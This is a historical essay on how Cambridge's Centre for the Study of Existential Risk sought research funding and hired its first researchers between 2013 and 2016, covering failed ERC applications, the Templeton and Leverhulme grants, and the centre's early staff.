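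## The search for research money, 2013 to 2014

In January 2013, within about two months of the press launch, the founders and FHI asked the European Research Council (ERC) to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". This was the founders' first and largest attempt to pay for researchers. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, an expert on what people owe to later generations, led the application. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that August that if it succeeded, CSER could expect to hire a full research team the following spring.

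By then the application had passed two rounds, and the applicants were waiting for a final decision due at the end of the year. It failed in the last round, though CSER announced afterwards that the ERC had ranked it highly.

### The odds in Brussels

Nobody involved seems to have named the ERC scheme they applied to, but it was very probably the Synergy Grant, a pilot scheme for small groups. Most ERC money goes to individual researchers, but Synergy applications needed two to four leaders, according to *ERC Synergy Grants*, the news site L24's copy of the results announcement. CSER's application had four. The dates fit too, since Agence Europe's *ERC continues pilot initiative on synergies* (2013) reports that the ERC announced the winners on 18 December 2013. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of at least three rounds, whereas the Synergy competition had two steps, but he may have been counting stages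 within a step.

If it was a Synergy application, its chances were very low. The European Commission's *On the European Research Council’s operations and realization of the objectives* (2014) reports 449 applications and 13 awards, a success rate of just under 3 per cent. In the ERC's three main competitions for individuals that year, the rate was between 8 and 12 per cent.

A new application probably had an even lower chance. Nine of the 13 winners had applied unsuccessfully in 2012, so only four awards went to applications that were new in 2013. CSER's was almost certainly new, because Price approached FHI about joint funding only after the November 2012 announcement. CSER could not revise its proposal and resubmit it in 2014, because the ERC held no Synergy competition that year while it reviewed the pilot.

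The founders also applied to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in the autumn of 2013, with the same result: a high ranking and no money. The title of that application and the sum it asked for do not seem to survive. (It was not the small joint application to the same council that FHI still had in its final round in April 2014, which would have paid for part of Anders Sandberg's salary and a half-time postdoc for a year.)

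### Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation

When a LessWrong reader asked how the ERC application had gone, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that it had always been unlikely to succeed, because the sum was large and the subject was not a "traditional" academic discipline. He thought several foundations might support the same research and planned to approach them early in 2014.

The size of the request is a weak explanation if this was a Synergy application. CSER later put the cost of the programme at about £5 million, or roughly €6 million at the time. That was about half the average Synergy Grant of €11.5 million, and the maximum was €15 million. The request was large only compared with the ERC's grants to individuals, which averaged between €1.5 million and €2.4 million.

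The lack of a traditional discipline is a better explanation. The ERC strongly encouraged Synergy applicants to combine fields, and the winning projects included one to make the first picture of a black hole and another on the environmental effects of a phosphorus shortage. But astronomers could judge whether the black hole project was likely to work, even if it also needed engineers and computer scientists. Existential risk had no comparable group of specialists who could vouch for a proposal.

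The European Research Council's selection process may have made this worse. According to the council's *ERC Synergy Grant Panel 2013*, five panels made the first selection, and only one covered the social sciences and humanities. Two philosophers, an economist and an astronomer would probably have sent their proposal there. A single panel of 22 people from all fields then made the final decision. A proposal on the end of civilisation had to compete with ones in physics and medicine, and most of the judges worked on neither philosophy nor risk. They had money for only 13 projects, so they could turn down a proposal without a strong objection to it.

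The ERC later funded research on the subject, awarding Bostrom €2 million in August 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). His project looked for a better rule than the "precautionary principle", under which people hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until scientists have resolved the uncertainty about it. Bostrom pointed out that the research needed to do this can itself be dangerous. For example, an experiment in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. He also thought that many such decisions depend more on moral questions, such as how much people owe to future generations, than on the remaining scientific ones.

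This was research on catastrophic risk, and it covered some of CSER's subjects, including AI and biotechnology. But Bostrom applied alone, for about a third of the money, and he asked a specific question that philosophers and decision theorists would recognise as part of their fields. By April 2014 FHI had also won a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, for work on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. Population ethics matters a great deal to people who worry about extinction, and it is also an established topic in philosophy departments.

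Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably right that the subject's lack of a discipline hurt the application, but the long odds alone are enough to explain its failure. The comparison with FHI is also slightly unfair to CSER, because FHI had been publishing for eight or nine years and could show funders what it had done with earlier grants, while CSER had no earlier grants or research staff.

### The accounts in April 2014

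The best record of CSER's money before 2015 is Nick Beckstead's interview with Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014. Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism as well as an FHI researcher, and he wanted to know how much more money each organisation could use well. Beckstead lists three sums for CSER:

- £60,000 in seed funding from Tallinn, some of which CSER had already spent
- a further £24,000, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week
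- a promise of £50,000 a year, which CSER expected to last for three years

The seed funding paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, the founders' travel, some administration, help with the website and the organisation of workshops. None of it went on research. The £50,000 a year was meant for a postdoc, but CSER needed another £20,000 a year to hire one.

CSER had therefore received £84,000 in the roughly two years since the founders made their plan public. The promised £150,000 would bring the total to £234,000. FHI, which had worked on existential risk at Oxford for nine years, had an annual budget of about £700,000 and reserves of £100,000. But it was not a rich institute either. It had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016, and the project that paid the salary of its director, Bostrom, was due to end in 18 months, in August 2015.

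CSER publicly thanked two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, for adding to Tallinn's gift. Wage worked in finance, belonged to 80,000 Hours and donated to the causes that his own research suggested were most important. He had helped set up The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to give to charity. Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office.

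CSER did not publish the size of either gift, and Tallinn is the only donor to CSER whom Beckstead names. No source shows whether the two donors provided the £24,000. Their money was to support a year of workshops, grant-writing, fundraising and publicity, and the £24,000 let Ó hÉigeartaigh do much the same work. But one or both of them may equally have provided the £50,000 a year.

Donors like Wage were still unusual. Carl Shulman had told GiveWell in September 2013 that some effective altruists prioritised the future but were not yet involved in this field, possibly because they had no recommendation they trusted. He thought many would be interested in contributing if GiveWell recommended something. CSER was hard to recommend because an evaluator could examine only its plans and the people behind them.

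### How much Tallinn gave

The sources give two very different figures for Tallinn's first gift. Popular Science wrote in 2018 that he had co-founded CSER in 2012 "with an initial outlay of close to $200,000". Beckstead converts £60,000 to $100,000, about half the magazine's figure. Adding the £24,000 brings the total to £84,000, or about $140,000, which is still less than the magazine's figure. The University of Cambridge's page for donors mentions a "generous donation" from Tallinn but gives no amount.

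The £60,000 figure for the seed gift is more reliable than the magazine's $200,000. It comes from the man who managed the money, in an interview meant to establish how much there was, while CSER was still spending it. The magazine's figure appeared more than four years later, in a profile of Tallinn that was mostly about AI. My guess is that Tallinn may have given more after April 2014, and that $200,000 could be his total for the early years, which the magazine mistook for the first payment. The magazine could also have simply got the number wrong.

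### What a year of research cost

Judging by FHI's costs, these sums could buy little research. FHI needed about £55,000 to employ a researcher for one year, including salary, payroll tax, pension, office rent and bare essentials. With travel, conferences and a share of the administrators' and supervisors' time, the figure rose to about £77,000. CSER expected to need a similar amount for a postdoc, £70,000 a year.

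At those prices, £84,000, CSER's entire income to date, would have paid for 1.1 to 1.5 years of one researcher's work. FHI expected a researcher to write about four papers a year as sole or main author, so the money would have funded perhaps four to six papers. The promised £50,000 a year was £5,000 less than the minimum annual cost of a researcher.

These prices applied to private money. Research councils require universities to charge them the "full economic cost" of a project, which includes a share of the university's general running costs and makes a year of a researcher's time considerably more expensive. FHI could usually avoid this for posts that philanthropists funded. Donations therefore bought more research per pound than research council grants, although the grants did more for the centre's reputation.

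CSER spent its first £84,000 on looking for more money. It could instead have ignored reputation, hired a researcher and had some papers to show by the end of 2014. The spending would pay for itself if it raised CSER's chance of winning a £1.5 million grant by six percentage points. An experienced manager working four days a week could plausibly make that much difference to an organisation whose founders all had other jobs. But a researcher's papers might also have helped the next application, since a lack of past results was one of CSER's weaknesses.

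### One postdoc, four or nine

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead three plans, for three amounts of money.

| Additional money | What CSER would do with it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Complete the funding for one postdoc, hire an assistant project manager and hold more events | Three years for the postdoc, one for the assistant |
| £1.5 million to £2 million | Hire a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator | Three years |
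| About £5 million | Carry out the ERC programme with a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator | Five years in the ERC application |

The budget for the smallest plan, £60,000 to £100,000, was tighter than it looks in the table. The £20,000 a year still needed for the postdoc came to £60,000 over three years, all of the lower amount. The assistant would cost another £25,000 to £35,000 for one year, and events and travel £10,000 to £20,000 a year. The budget could cover these costs for one year but not for three.

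Ó hÉigeartaigh was not very excited by this plan anyway. He thought one postdoc working for a few years would be a poor test of the project, and wanted something close to the middle plan, with a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of postdocs. He seems right, because a lone postdoc in a centre without a research director would have to cover philosophy, biology and computer science, or else study only one of the risks in the centre's remit. CSER itself had thought of attaching the postdoc to a larger project, but it did not yet have one.

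He saw another use for small donations. One foundation had expressed interest, and it usually paid half the cost of the projects it supported. He thought the most direct route to a full launch might be for CSER to cover the other half of its first-year costs with its seed funding and private gifts.

CSER still had much less money than it needed. If the project was the middle plan, its first year would cost roughly £500,000 to £670,000, and CSER's half would be at least £250,000. Even if CSER had spent none of its £84,000, the first year of the promised money would have brought its total to only £134,000.

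The middle plan would pay for four postdocs for three years each, or 12 researcher-years. At FHI's rates, they would cost between £660,000 and £920,000, roughly half of the budget. The rest would have to cover the director, the administrator, events and whatever the university charged. Beckstead notes that a professor costs an employer much more than an ordinary researcher does, so the director alone could take up a good part of the remaining money.

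Money was the main obstacle to the first two plans. GiveWell's 2013 notes mention "other possible employees ready for when it gets funding", and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected trouble only in finding a full-time director. For the £5 million plan, however, he expected moderate difficulty in filling the last four or five of the eight or nine postdoc positions. If the ERC had approved the grant, CSER would have had to recruit about half of its researchers from a field that barely existed, within months of getting its first full-time employee.

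### Who should pay

Some people who cared about existential risk disliked this search for grants. The LessWrong reader who wanted the organisers to give their own money and time complained in 2013 that the result was more competition for funds than work against the risks. He said other organisations in the field had the same problem, the Lifeboat Foundation most of all, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done the most notable work without any visible funding.

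The last point was wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had time to write because others had already raised the money. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the Oxford Martin School had visibly funded Bostrom's work on existential risk, but he did not want to speak for Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute was paying Yudkowsky $80,000 a year in 2011.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were not wealthy enough to fund a research centre themselves. Tallinn had more money, but he was also funding MIRI, FHI and other organisations. None of the three founders could give up his other work for CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought doing so would be a mistake anyway, because they would lose the influence and earning power that made them useful.

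He added that outside money, especially from respected academic funders, "probably looks more reputable" than money from a centre's own organisers. When a research council pays for a project, other academics know that independent reviewers have examined it, whereas a founder's money shows only that the founder believes in it. CSER needed outside funding more than usual for this reason, because its founders were trying to convince people that the subject was respectable at all.

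But an application brings that credibility only if it succeeds, and by early 2014 both of CSER's applications to public funders had failed. The argument also doesn't explain why Tallinn didn't cover the £20,000-a-year shortfall in funding for the first postdoc. Popular Science reports that by 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to MIRI and more than $310,000 to FHI, so he could probably have afforded the shortfall of about $33,000 a year.

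He may have had good reasons for leaving it. By 2018 he was spreading his money among 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping one would work, and CSER meant to spend much of its effort on other risks. Other donors also find it easier to stay away when a founder fills every gap. Neither he nor Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have explained the decision, if there was one.

The reader who complained was right that CSER spent much of its time on fundraising. In April 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that its top priority was still to raise enough money to begin research. He answered the complaint by saying that fundraising is a large part of setting up any new research centre. That is true, and the alternative was probably worse. If the three founders, who were busy, had tried to do the research themselves in their spare time, they would have written a few more essays but would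 not have built a centre.

### The application of May 2014

In April 2014 CSER was preparing to ask a major foundation for £1.5 million, the minimum needed for the middle plan and less than a third of the cost of the ERC programme. A private foundation also did not have to send the proposal to a panel that was judging proposals on subjects as different as black holes and eye treatments.

Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to submit the £1.5 million application in late May 2014 and expected an answer in November, two years after the press launch. Beckstead's notes do not name the foundation. The Templeton World Charity Foundation grant that eventually paid for CSER's main research project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, began in October 2015.

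## The grants of 2015 and the first researchers

CSER's applications began to succeed in the late summer of 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posted on LessWrong as sean o h, wrote there that the centre seemed to have won its first foundation grant, although the letter with the official terms was still a week away. He and his colleagues were already finishing another application, for considerably more money. His comment has no date, but he mentioned a meeting in Berlin on 19 September as still to come. (That meeting was apparently also his explanation for *The Guardian*'s report that the centre would soon be properly up and running.)

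Ó hÉigeartaigh made the news public the following spring in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, reporting "considerable recent success in grantwriting and fundraising" and saying that CSER would recruit a full team of researchers over the year. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for Sean_o_h, another of his user names, dates the announcement to 26 March 2015.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

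In the months between, concern about AI gained respected supporters. From 2 to 5 January 2015, leading AI researchers met in Puerto Rico for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to the *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it was the first conference the institute had organised. FLI is an American organisation, founded in 2014, that works to steer new technologies away from large-scale risks. The participants included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. They met in private, under a rule that let them repeat what they had heard but not reveal who had said it.

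Accounts of CSER's part in the conference differ. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence* names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and CSER as joint organisers and Tallinn as the funder. CSER also called itself a co-organiser in *CSER seminar February 20th*, which announced a talk by its adviser Murray Shanahan, who had sat on the conference's scientific committee. FLI credits Tallinn, itself and CSER with "funding and organizational support", but its list of seven local organisers includes neither Ó hÉigeartaigh nor any of CSER's founders. Two years later, in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), CSER named only FLI as the organiser. CSER, which had at most one full-time manager, was probably the junior partner.

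The conference led to an open letter calling for more research on "robust and beneficial" AI. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of DeepMind, a research director at Microsoft and the president of the main professional society for AI. Hawking, Musk and CSER's three founders also signed.

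These signatories were more useful to CSER than another famous physicist would have been, because many of them built AI systems. But a scientist could sign a call for "beneficial" AI without expecting a catastrophe, so the letter is weak evidence that the signatories shared Tallinn's fears.

Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants. That was roughly 70 times what CSER had received by April 2014. None of it went directly to CSER, although a joint project with Oxford later won a share.

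The conference can't have prompted CSER's own applications, since Ó hÉigeartaigh was finishing the large one months earlier. It may have reassured a foundation that was still deciding, but nobody involved seems to have said so. By June 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that funding for work on existential risk and the number of places where people could do it well had "improved dramatically". The European grant to Bostrom that the Oxford Martin School announced that August fits his impression.

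### What the Templeton grant was for

CSER's largest grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which awarded $2,744,668 for Managing Extreme Technological Risk. Price directed the project, which ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. In his curriculum vitae, Ó hÉigeartaigh put the sum at £1.8 million, which fits the exchange rate of the time.

In the project description, the researchers restated the founders' case that new technologies might soon bring catastrophe and that scientists had hardly studied the danger. They planned to begin with a preliminary model of what it takes to study and manage such risks, put some of it into practice, and revise it in light of their successes and failures. They promised scientific papers, practical advice on reducing the risks, and a much larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who understood the task.

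It is hard to learn from failure when the failure would end civilisation. In three years the team could find out whether officials used its advice or whether experts accepted its methods, but not whether it had made a catastrophe less likely. Progress in building a community was easier to check, and community building was also what Price had always said he was good at.

The foundation lists the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes". Extreme technological risk had no obvious category at a private foundation or a research council, but the foundation funded the work anyway.

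It is less clear how many researchers the grant paid for. In October 2015 CSER advertised four posts for the project, three for postdocs and one for an academic project manager who would also do research. Ó hÉigeartaigh later told Sergay that the Cambridge conservation biologist William Sutherland was also on the Templeton project. The foundation gives no figure, but the number would be five if the grant also covered a researcher who worked with Sutherland.

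Researchers' salaries probably took up less than half of the money. At FHI's rate of £77,000 per person a year, including travel and support, employing four people from January 2016 to September 2018 would have cost about £850,000. CSER now had funding for half of Price's time, so some of the rest presumably paid for him, and some for workshops and the university's charges.

In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was about to approach a major foundation to fund the middle plan, which was for a director and four postdocs for three years at £1.5 million to £2 million. The Templeton project had the same length, a similar number of posts and a sum in the middle of that range, so the grant very likely came from the 2014 application or a revised version of it.

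But the dates fit only loosely. Ó hÉigeartaigh had meant to apply in late May 2014, and he was still finishing a large application around the beginning of September. Either he ran about three months late or CSER made two large applications that year. No source names the foundation he approached in May, so the connection is an inference.

### The other grants

Ó hÉigeartaigh's curriculum vitae, which is undated but seems to come from 2015, lists four grants that he held jointly with others.

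| Project | Sum | Funder | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | £1.8 million | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Three years |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million | Several, not named | Two years |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million | Not named | Not known |
| Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy, with Oxford | £1 million | Future of Life Institute | Not known |

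The grants total £3.9 million, or £2.9 million without the project that CSER shared with Oxford. The founders had raised £84,000 in their first two years. While the grants for Managing Extreme Technological Risk and Towards a Science overlapped, they brought in about £1 million a year. The five-year, £5 million programme that the European Research Council had refused to fund would have brought in the same amount each year, but for longer.

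FLI's AI safety grants programme, which Musk's donation had made possible, funded a joint centre under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015).

The funders of the other two projects are harder to identify. In *Fundraising Success*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) later thanked the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, among others, but did not match them to projects. The Grantham Foundation is the natural candidate for the environmental grant, and it later funded another research post at CSER. By 2016 CSER's public lectures carried the Blavatnik name, so that foundation may have supported events rather than research.

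Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk was separate from the Templeton project, despite their similar titles. According to *Postdoctoral researcher*, a job notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dated April 2015, it was a two-year project under Price, with posts starting that autumn. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists it in his curriculum vitae as "complementary" to the Templeton project and says that its £0.8 million came from combined sources. Some of that money probably came from the first foundation grant that he had mentioned in 2014, since the next application was for a considerably larger sum.

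In practice the projects overlapped a great deal. Each was meant to produce general methods for managing extreme technological risk, and CSER advertised two research topics under both.

### An advertisement for almost anyone

In the spring round, CSER offered up to four two-year posts under Towards a Science. Applicants needed a doctorate by their start date and had until 24 April 2015 to send a research proposal of up to 1,500 words. Three projects were "shovel-ready", each with a senior academic to guide it:

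- the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk, with Partha Dasgupta
- horizon-scanning, with William Sutherland
- responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy

The ethics project started from cost-benefit analysis, in which economists add up the expected gains and losses of a policy. CSER thought the standard method had limitations as a guide to extreme risks. The researcher was to identify these, develop a better version, and use it to compare work on extreme risks with other global priorities. The whole case for donating to CSER depended on this comparison. Three years after the founders made their plan public, they still had nobody working on the comparison full-time.

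CSER also invited people to propose projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that some of the money came with few conditions, so this was a good time to find out "what people, and ideas, are out there". He expected later rounds to be much more restricted. The job notice for the posts listed leading further funding applications among the duties.

A LessWrong reader called leplen found the advertisement confusing. The three senior academics were an economist, a conservation biologist and a man with a doctorate in geography, and leplen couldn't see what they had in common. Leplen also couldn't tell which journals would publish the research, or what jobs the postdocs could expect to get two years later.

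In a second comment, leplen had no complaint about the three ready projects, in which a postdoc would work for one professor in a well-defined field, but saw a difficulty for all the other postdocs. A postdoc is normally a sort of apprentice to an expert in the same subject. At a centre with no such expert, the postdoc might become a general helper on other people's projects or have to invent a new line of research alone. An applicant to an older group could guess which from its publications, but CSER had hardly any. Leplen granted that the problem was difficult even to describe, since no part of a university obviously covers "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die".

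Price had no account on the site, so he replied through Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote that the three academics shared an interest in applying their expertise to extreme risks from new technologies. He didn't want to list the possible fields because some applicants would have ideas that CSER had not thought of. He expected the postdocs to publish mainly in their home fields' journals, which would spread awareness there, and most of them to go on to careers in those fields.

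Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER would arrange supervision case by case, often with one adviser inside the centre and another elsewhere. In 2014, for example, he had worked on a proposal with a candidate who wanted to study the risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles. CSER could help with the policy side but not the physics, so the candidate would have spent part of the time with a climate specialist's group in Germany. He also offered to read half a page from anyone unsure whether to apply.

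Someone helping CSER on a casual basis agreed that future advertisements should be more specific. He added, as a "minor 'argument from authority'", that anyone who trusted FHI's judgement should trust CSER.

Leplen said that the answers made the job sound much more attractive. The answers on publishing and how to apply were good, but those on supervision were weaker. The funder had rejected the one project that Ó hÉigeartaigh gave as an example, so nobody had yet tried the arrangement at CSER. Price was confident about careers, but this too was a forecast. A philosophy department might well hire someone who had spent two years studying extinction and published in philosophy journals, but in April 2015 he could not name a former CSER postdoc who had found such a job.

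CSER seems to have taken the complaint about vagueness seriously. *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (Sean OH and Ryan, 2015) listed seven disciplines, from economics to arms control policy.

### Where the best candidates came from

When a reader asked in June 2015 how recruitment had gone, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the ten best candidates had come in roughly equal numbers from three sources: the existential risk community, ordinary academic job boards and departmental emails, and specialist networks that CSER had contacted directly. He thought everyone CSER had chosen was new to existential risk.

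In 2012, Price had hoped to recruit philosophy students from Tallinn's circle who already spent much of their time on the subject. CSER instead brought in outsiders, at least among its researchers, which partly eases the worry on LessWrong that the same few people would end up running every organisation in the field.

Finding the first researchers took a lot of work. Ó hÉigeartaigh emailed the top 10 to 20 departments in the most relevant fields and wrote to small research centres whose work he admired, asking each for further names. He contacted Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, and Tetlock put him in touch with people at the Good Judgment Project, a large study of how well people predict world events. They directed him to other centres. Eventually he heard from an applicant at an Australian centre for biosecurity risk whose director he hadn't known of. He doubted he would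 have time to recruit so heavily again.

The reader also asked whether the field was short of money or of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh would not rule out a shortage of people. He said the list of applicants was long and the best were good enough "on this occasion", but there could have been more strong candidates, and FHI was hiring too. The two groups recommended some of their unsuccessful candidates to each other. He suspected that many of the people the field needed were finishing doctorates elsewhere and had never considered joining it.

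CSER filled three of the four possible posts, and in October it introduced the new researchers. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science with a Cambridge background, had arrived from Google in September. Yang Liu came from Columbia University in October to work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, as it applies to advanced AI. Bonnie Wintle, from the Australian centre, would start in February 2016 and lead the horizon-scanning work with Sutherland's group. She had helped to develop automated horizon-scanning tools with money from an American intelligence research agency.

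Only Wintle's post matched one of the ready projects. Avin was still sketching several possible projects and planned to settle on some after a visit to FHI. Liu's work suited Price, who was interested in decision theory himself, and CSER hoped Liu would connect MIRI's research with academics who could contribute to it.

### The four autumn posts

CSER advertised again on 5 October 2015, this time for four posts on the Templeton project, to start in January 2016 or soon afterwards (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015). Applicants had much less room for their own ideas than before.

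Two of the posts revived projects from the spring. The evaluation post, again under Dasgupta, now also covered population ethics and how to weigh a very small probability of a very large payoff. The post on responsible innovation was about how to make developers of powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging innovation. One approach was to study how societies had governed earlier technologies.

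The third post was new, and its holder would examine whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing extreme technological risk, and whether some "tweaking" of scientific practice could help. One topic was inductive risk, the harm that can follow when scientists accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. A standard of proof that works well for most research may be dangerous if the hypothesis is that an experiment could kill millions. The researcher would also consider whether to encourage more unconventional thinking about these risks.

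The academic project manager would coordinate the research, present it to funders and officials, and help raise more money. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the lack of such a person CSER's biggest bottleneck. By then he had left FHI and was running the centre full-time.

The deadline was 12 November, six weeks into the grant. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the evaluation post was funded until 30 September 2018, so it could last at most two years and nine months from the earliest possible start date.

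CSER expected to have nine or ten postdocs by the next year. The failed European application would have paid for eight or nine.

### The team in August 2016

On 31 August 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that CSER had grown from one researcher to eight since September 2015. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* names the following people besides him and Price.

| Researcher | Subject | Start |
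|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Classifying global catastrophic risk scenarios | September 2015 |
| Yang Liu | Decision theory for advanced AI | October 2015 |
| Bonnie Wintle | Horizon-scanning for catastrophic risk | February 2016 (planned) |
| Catherine Rhodes | Biological risk and biotechnology governance; project management | 2016 |
| Julius Weitzdorfer | Law, governance and catastrophic risk | By August 2016 |
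| Simon Beard | Population ethics and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis | By August 2016 |
| Adrian Currie | Extreme risk and the culture of science | By August 2016 |
| Tatsuya Amano | Catastrophic environmental risk | September 2016 |

Only seven of the eight people in the table had started by then, so the figure of eight includes either Amano, who was about to arrive, or one of the two directors. Beard, Currie and Rhodes clearly match three of the autumn posts. Weitzdorfer may have filled the fourth, on responsible innovation, though his subject was disaster law.

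CSER advertised Amano's position separately in April 2016, seeking someone to study how ecological changes might combine with each other, or with political changes, to cause a catastrophe. In *Environmental risk postdoctoral research position at CSER*, Seán asked effective altruists to spread the word because neither his nor Price's contacts were mainly in that field. He had at first held off posting it on their forum because he was unsure whether they considered the environment a priority. One reader was pleased to see CSER "finally coming into its own".

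The researchers had a few results after their first year. Liu and Price had written several papers on decision theory, one of which was under review at a philosophy journal. Wintle and Sutherland had published one paper on methods for horizon-scanning and were preparing another. Avin was leading a group project on the critical systems that people need to survive, including those a global catastrophe might knock out. Most of the other work still consisted of plans for papers and workshops, which is normal for people less than eight months into their jobs.

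### What the grants would not pay for

The founders had started CSER because they were worried about dangerous machines and engineered viruses, but in its first year it hired nobody to build AI systems or work with viruses. Four of the first seven researchers were philosophers by training or subject, one was a lawyer, and Rhodes studied how governments control biotechnology. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER's first successful grants had "a heavy philosophy and social science component", which he attributed partly to its early leadership, reputation and opportunities. A philosophy professor directed the main project, and a humanities institute hosted it.

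This suited some of the work. How much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster is a question for philosophers and economists. But in 2012 Price and Tallinn had called for research into how dangerous AI was, and a team without AI researchers could do little to find out. To get the expertise it lacked, CSER set up joint discussions and projects with Cambridge's machine learning group and its synthetic biologists. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected later grants to let CSER hire more scientists.

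Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that most of the grants did not allow CSER to hire people for management, communications or fundraising, and that it was "heavily constrained" in these areas compared with similar organisations. Rhodes had to combine project management with her own research. In August 2016 CSER was about to interview candidates for an administrator's job and hoped to recruit another project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh apologised to effective altruists for telling them so little that year, explaining that setting up the projects had taken all his time.

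In 2014, CSER's early private gifts were paying for a manager, travel and events but no research. Now research money was fairly plentiful, but CSER again needed private gifts for things its funders didn't cover. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that unrestricted money would let him, for example, hold a workshop at short notice, support a promising doctoral student, or contribute to a project so that a larger funder would pay for the rest.

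CSER's most serious limit was that its funding would end in September 2018, three years after the first postdoc arrived, unless it won new grants. It had already committed all its current grant money. Some of its researchers would have to think about their next jobs almost as soon as they had begun. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore planned to spend the next two years looking for longer-term funding, and not to expand much further.

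CSER got through 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave it a second grant, which the foundation's *Explore the projects we’ve funded* lists as $1,606,435 from 2019. The new project, A Science of Global Risk, extended the work to subjects such as pandemics and the loss of biodiversity. In describing it, the foundation calls the 2015 project a successful "pilot". However, the second grant was about 40 per cent smaller than the first, so CSER still had to find other donors.

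### Ten million pounds for AI

The largest award of 2015 was £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust for a separate centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which would study the opportunities and challenges of AI. The University of Cambridge announced the award on 3 December. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that he and others had developed the proposal at CSER but that the new centre would be independent of it. Price would direct it, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom at Oxford, Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley would lead its branches.

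The sum was more than three times CSER's £2.9 million and covered only one of the four risks on the founders' original list. The new centre could also offer a decade of funding, which CSER could not. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped this would help turn the study of AI's long-term effects into a field "in which the best talents can be expected to have lasting careers".

The proposal had three advantages over CSER's failed applications. The Leverhulme Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", so an unusual subject was less of a handicap. AI, unlike existential risk, is an established discipline, with prominent researchers who could join the project and vouch for it. The new centre would also study the benefits of AI and nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons, as well as catastrophe, so a funder could support it without taking a view on human extinction.

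CSER gained a partner in Cambridge with money for AI research, but had to share its leaders with the new centre. Price, who already divided his time between CSER and the Faculty of Philosophy, now had a second centre to direct. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh described the new centre as a "major side project" that CSER had spun off, although it had more funding than CSER.

The new centre was also slow to start. It launched on 19 October 2016, according to the University of Cambridge (2016), and planned to bring in its first researchers the following April. It expected to create about ten postdoc positions, five of them in Cambridge.

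### After the founding years

CSER is still operating in 2026. According to its website, it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023, along with the Leverhulme centre. Money from the Future of Life Institute allowed CSER to create a five-year post for a director, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge*, and Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023. CSER admitted its first students to a master's course in global risk and resilience in October 2025. The university advertised for another academic to help teach the course (*Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). FHI, which had lent CSER its first manager, closed in April 2024.
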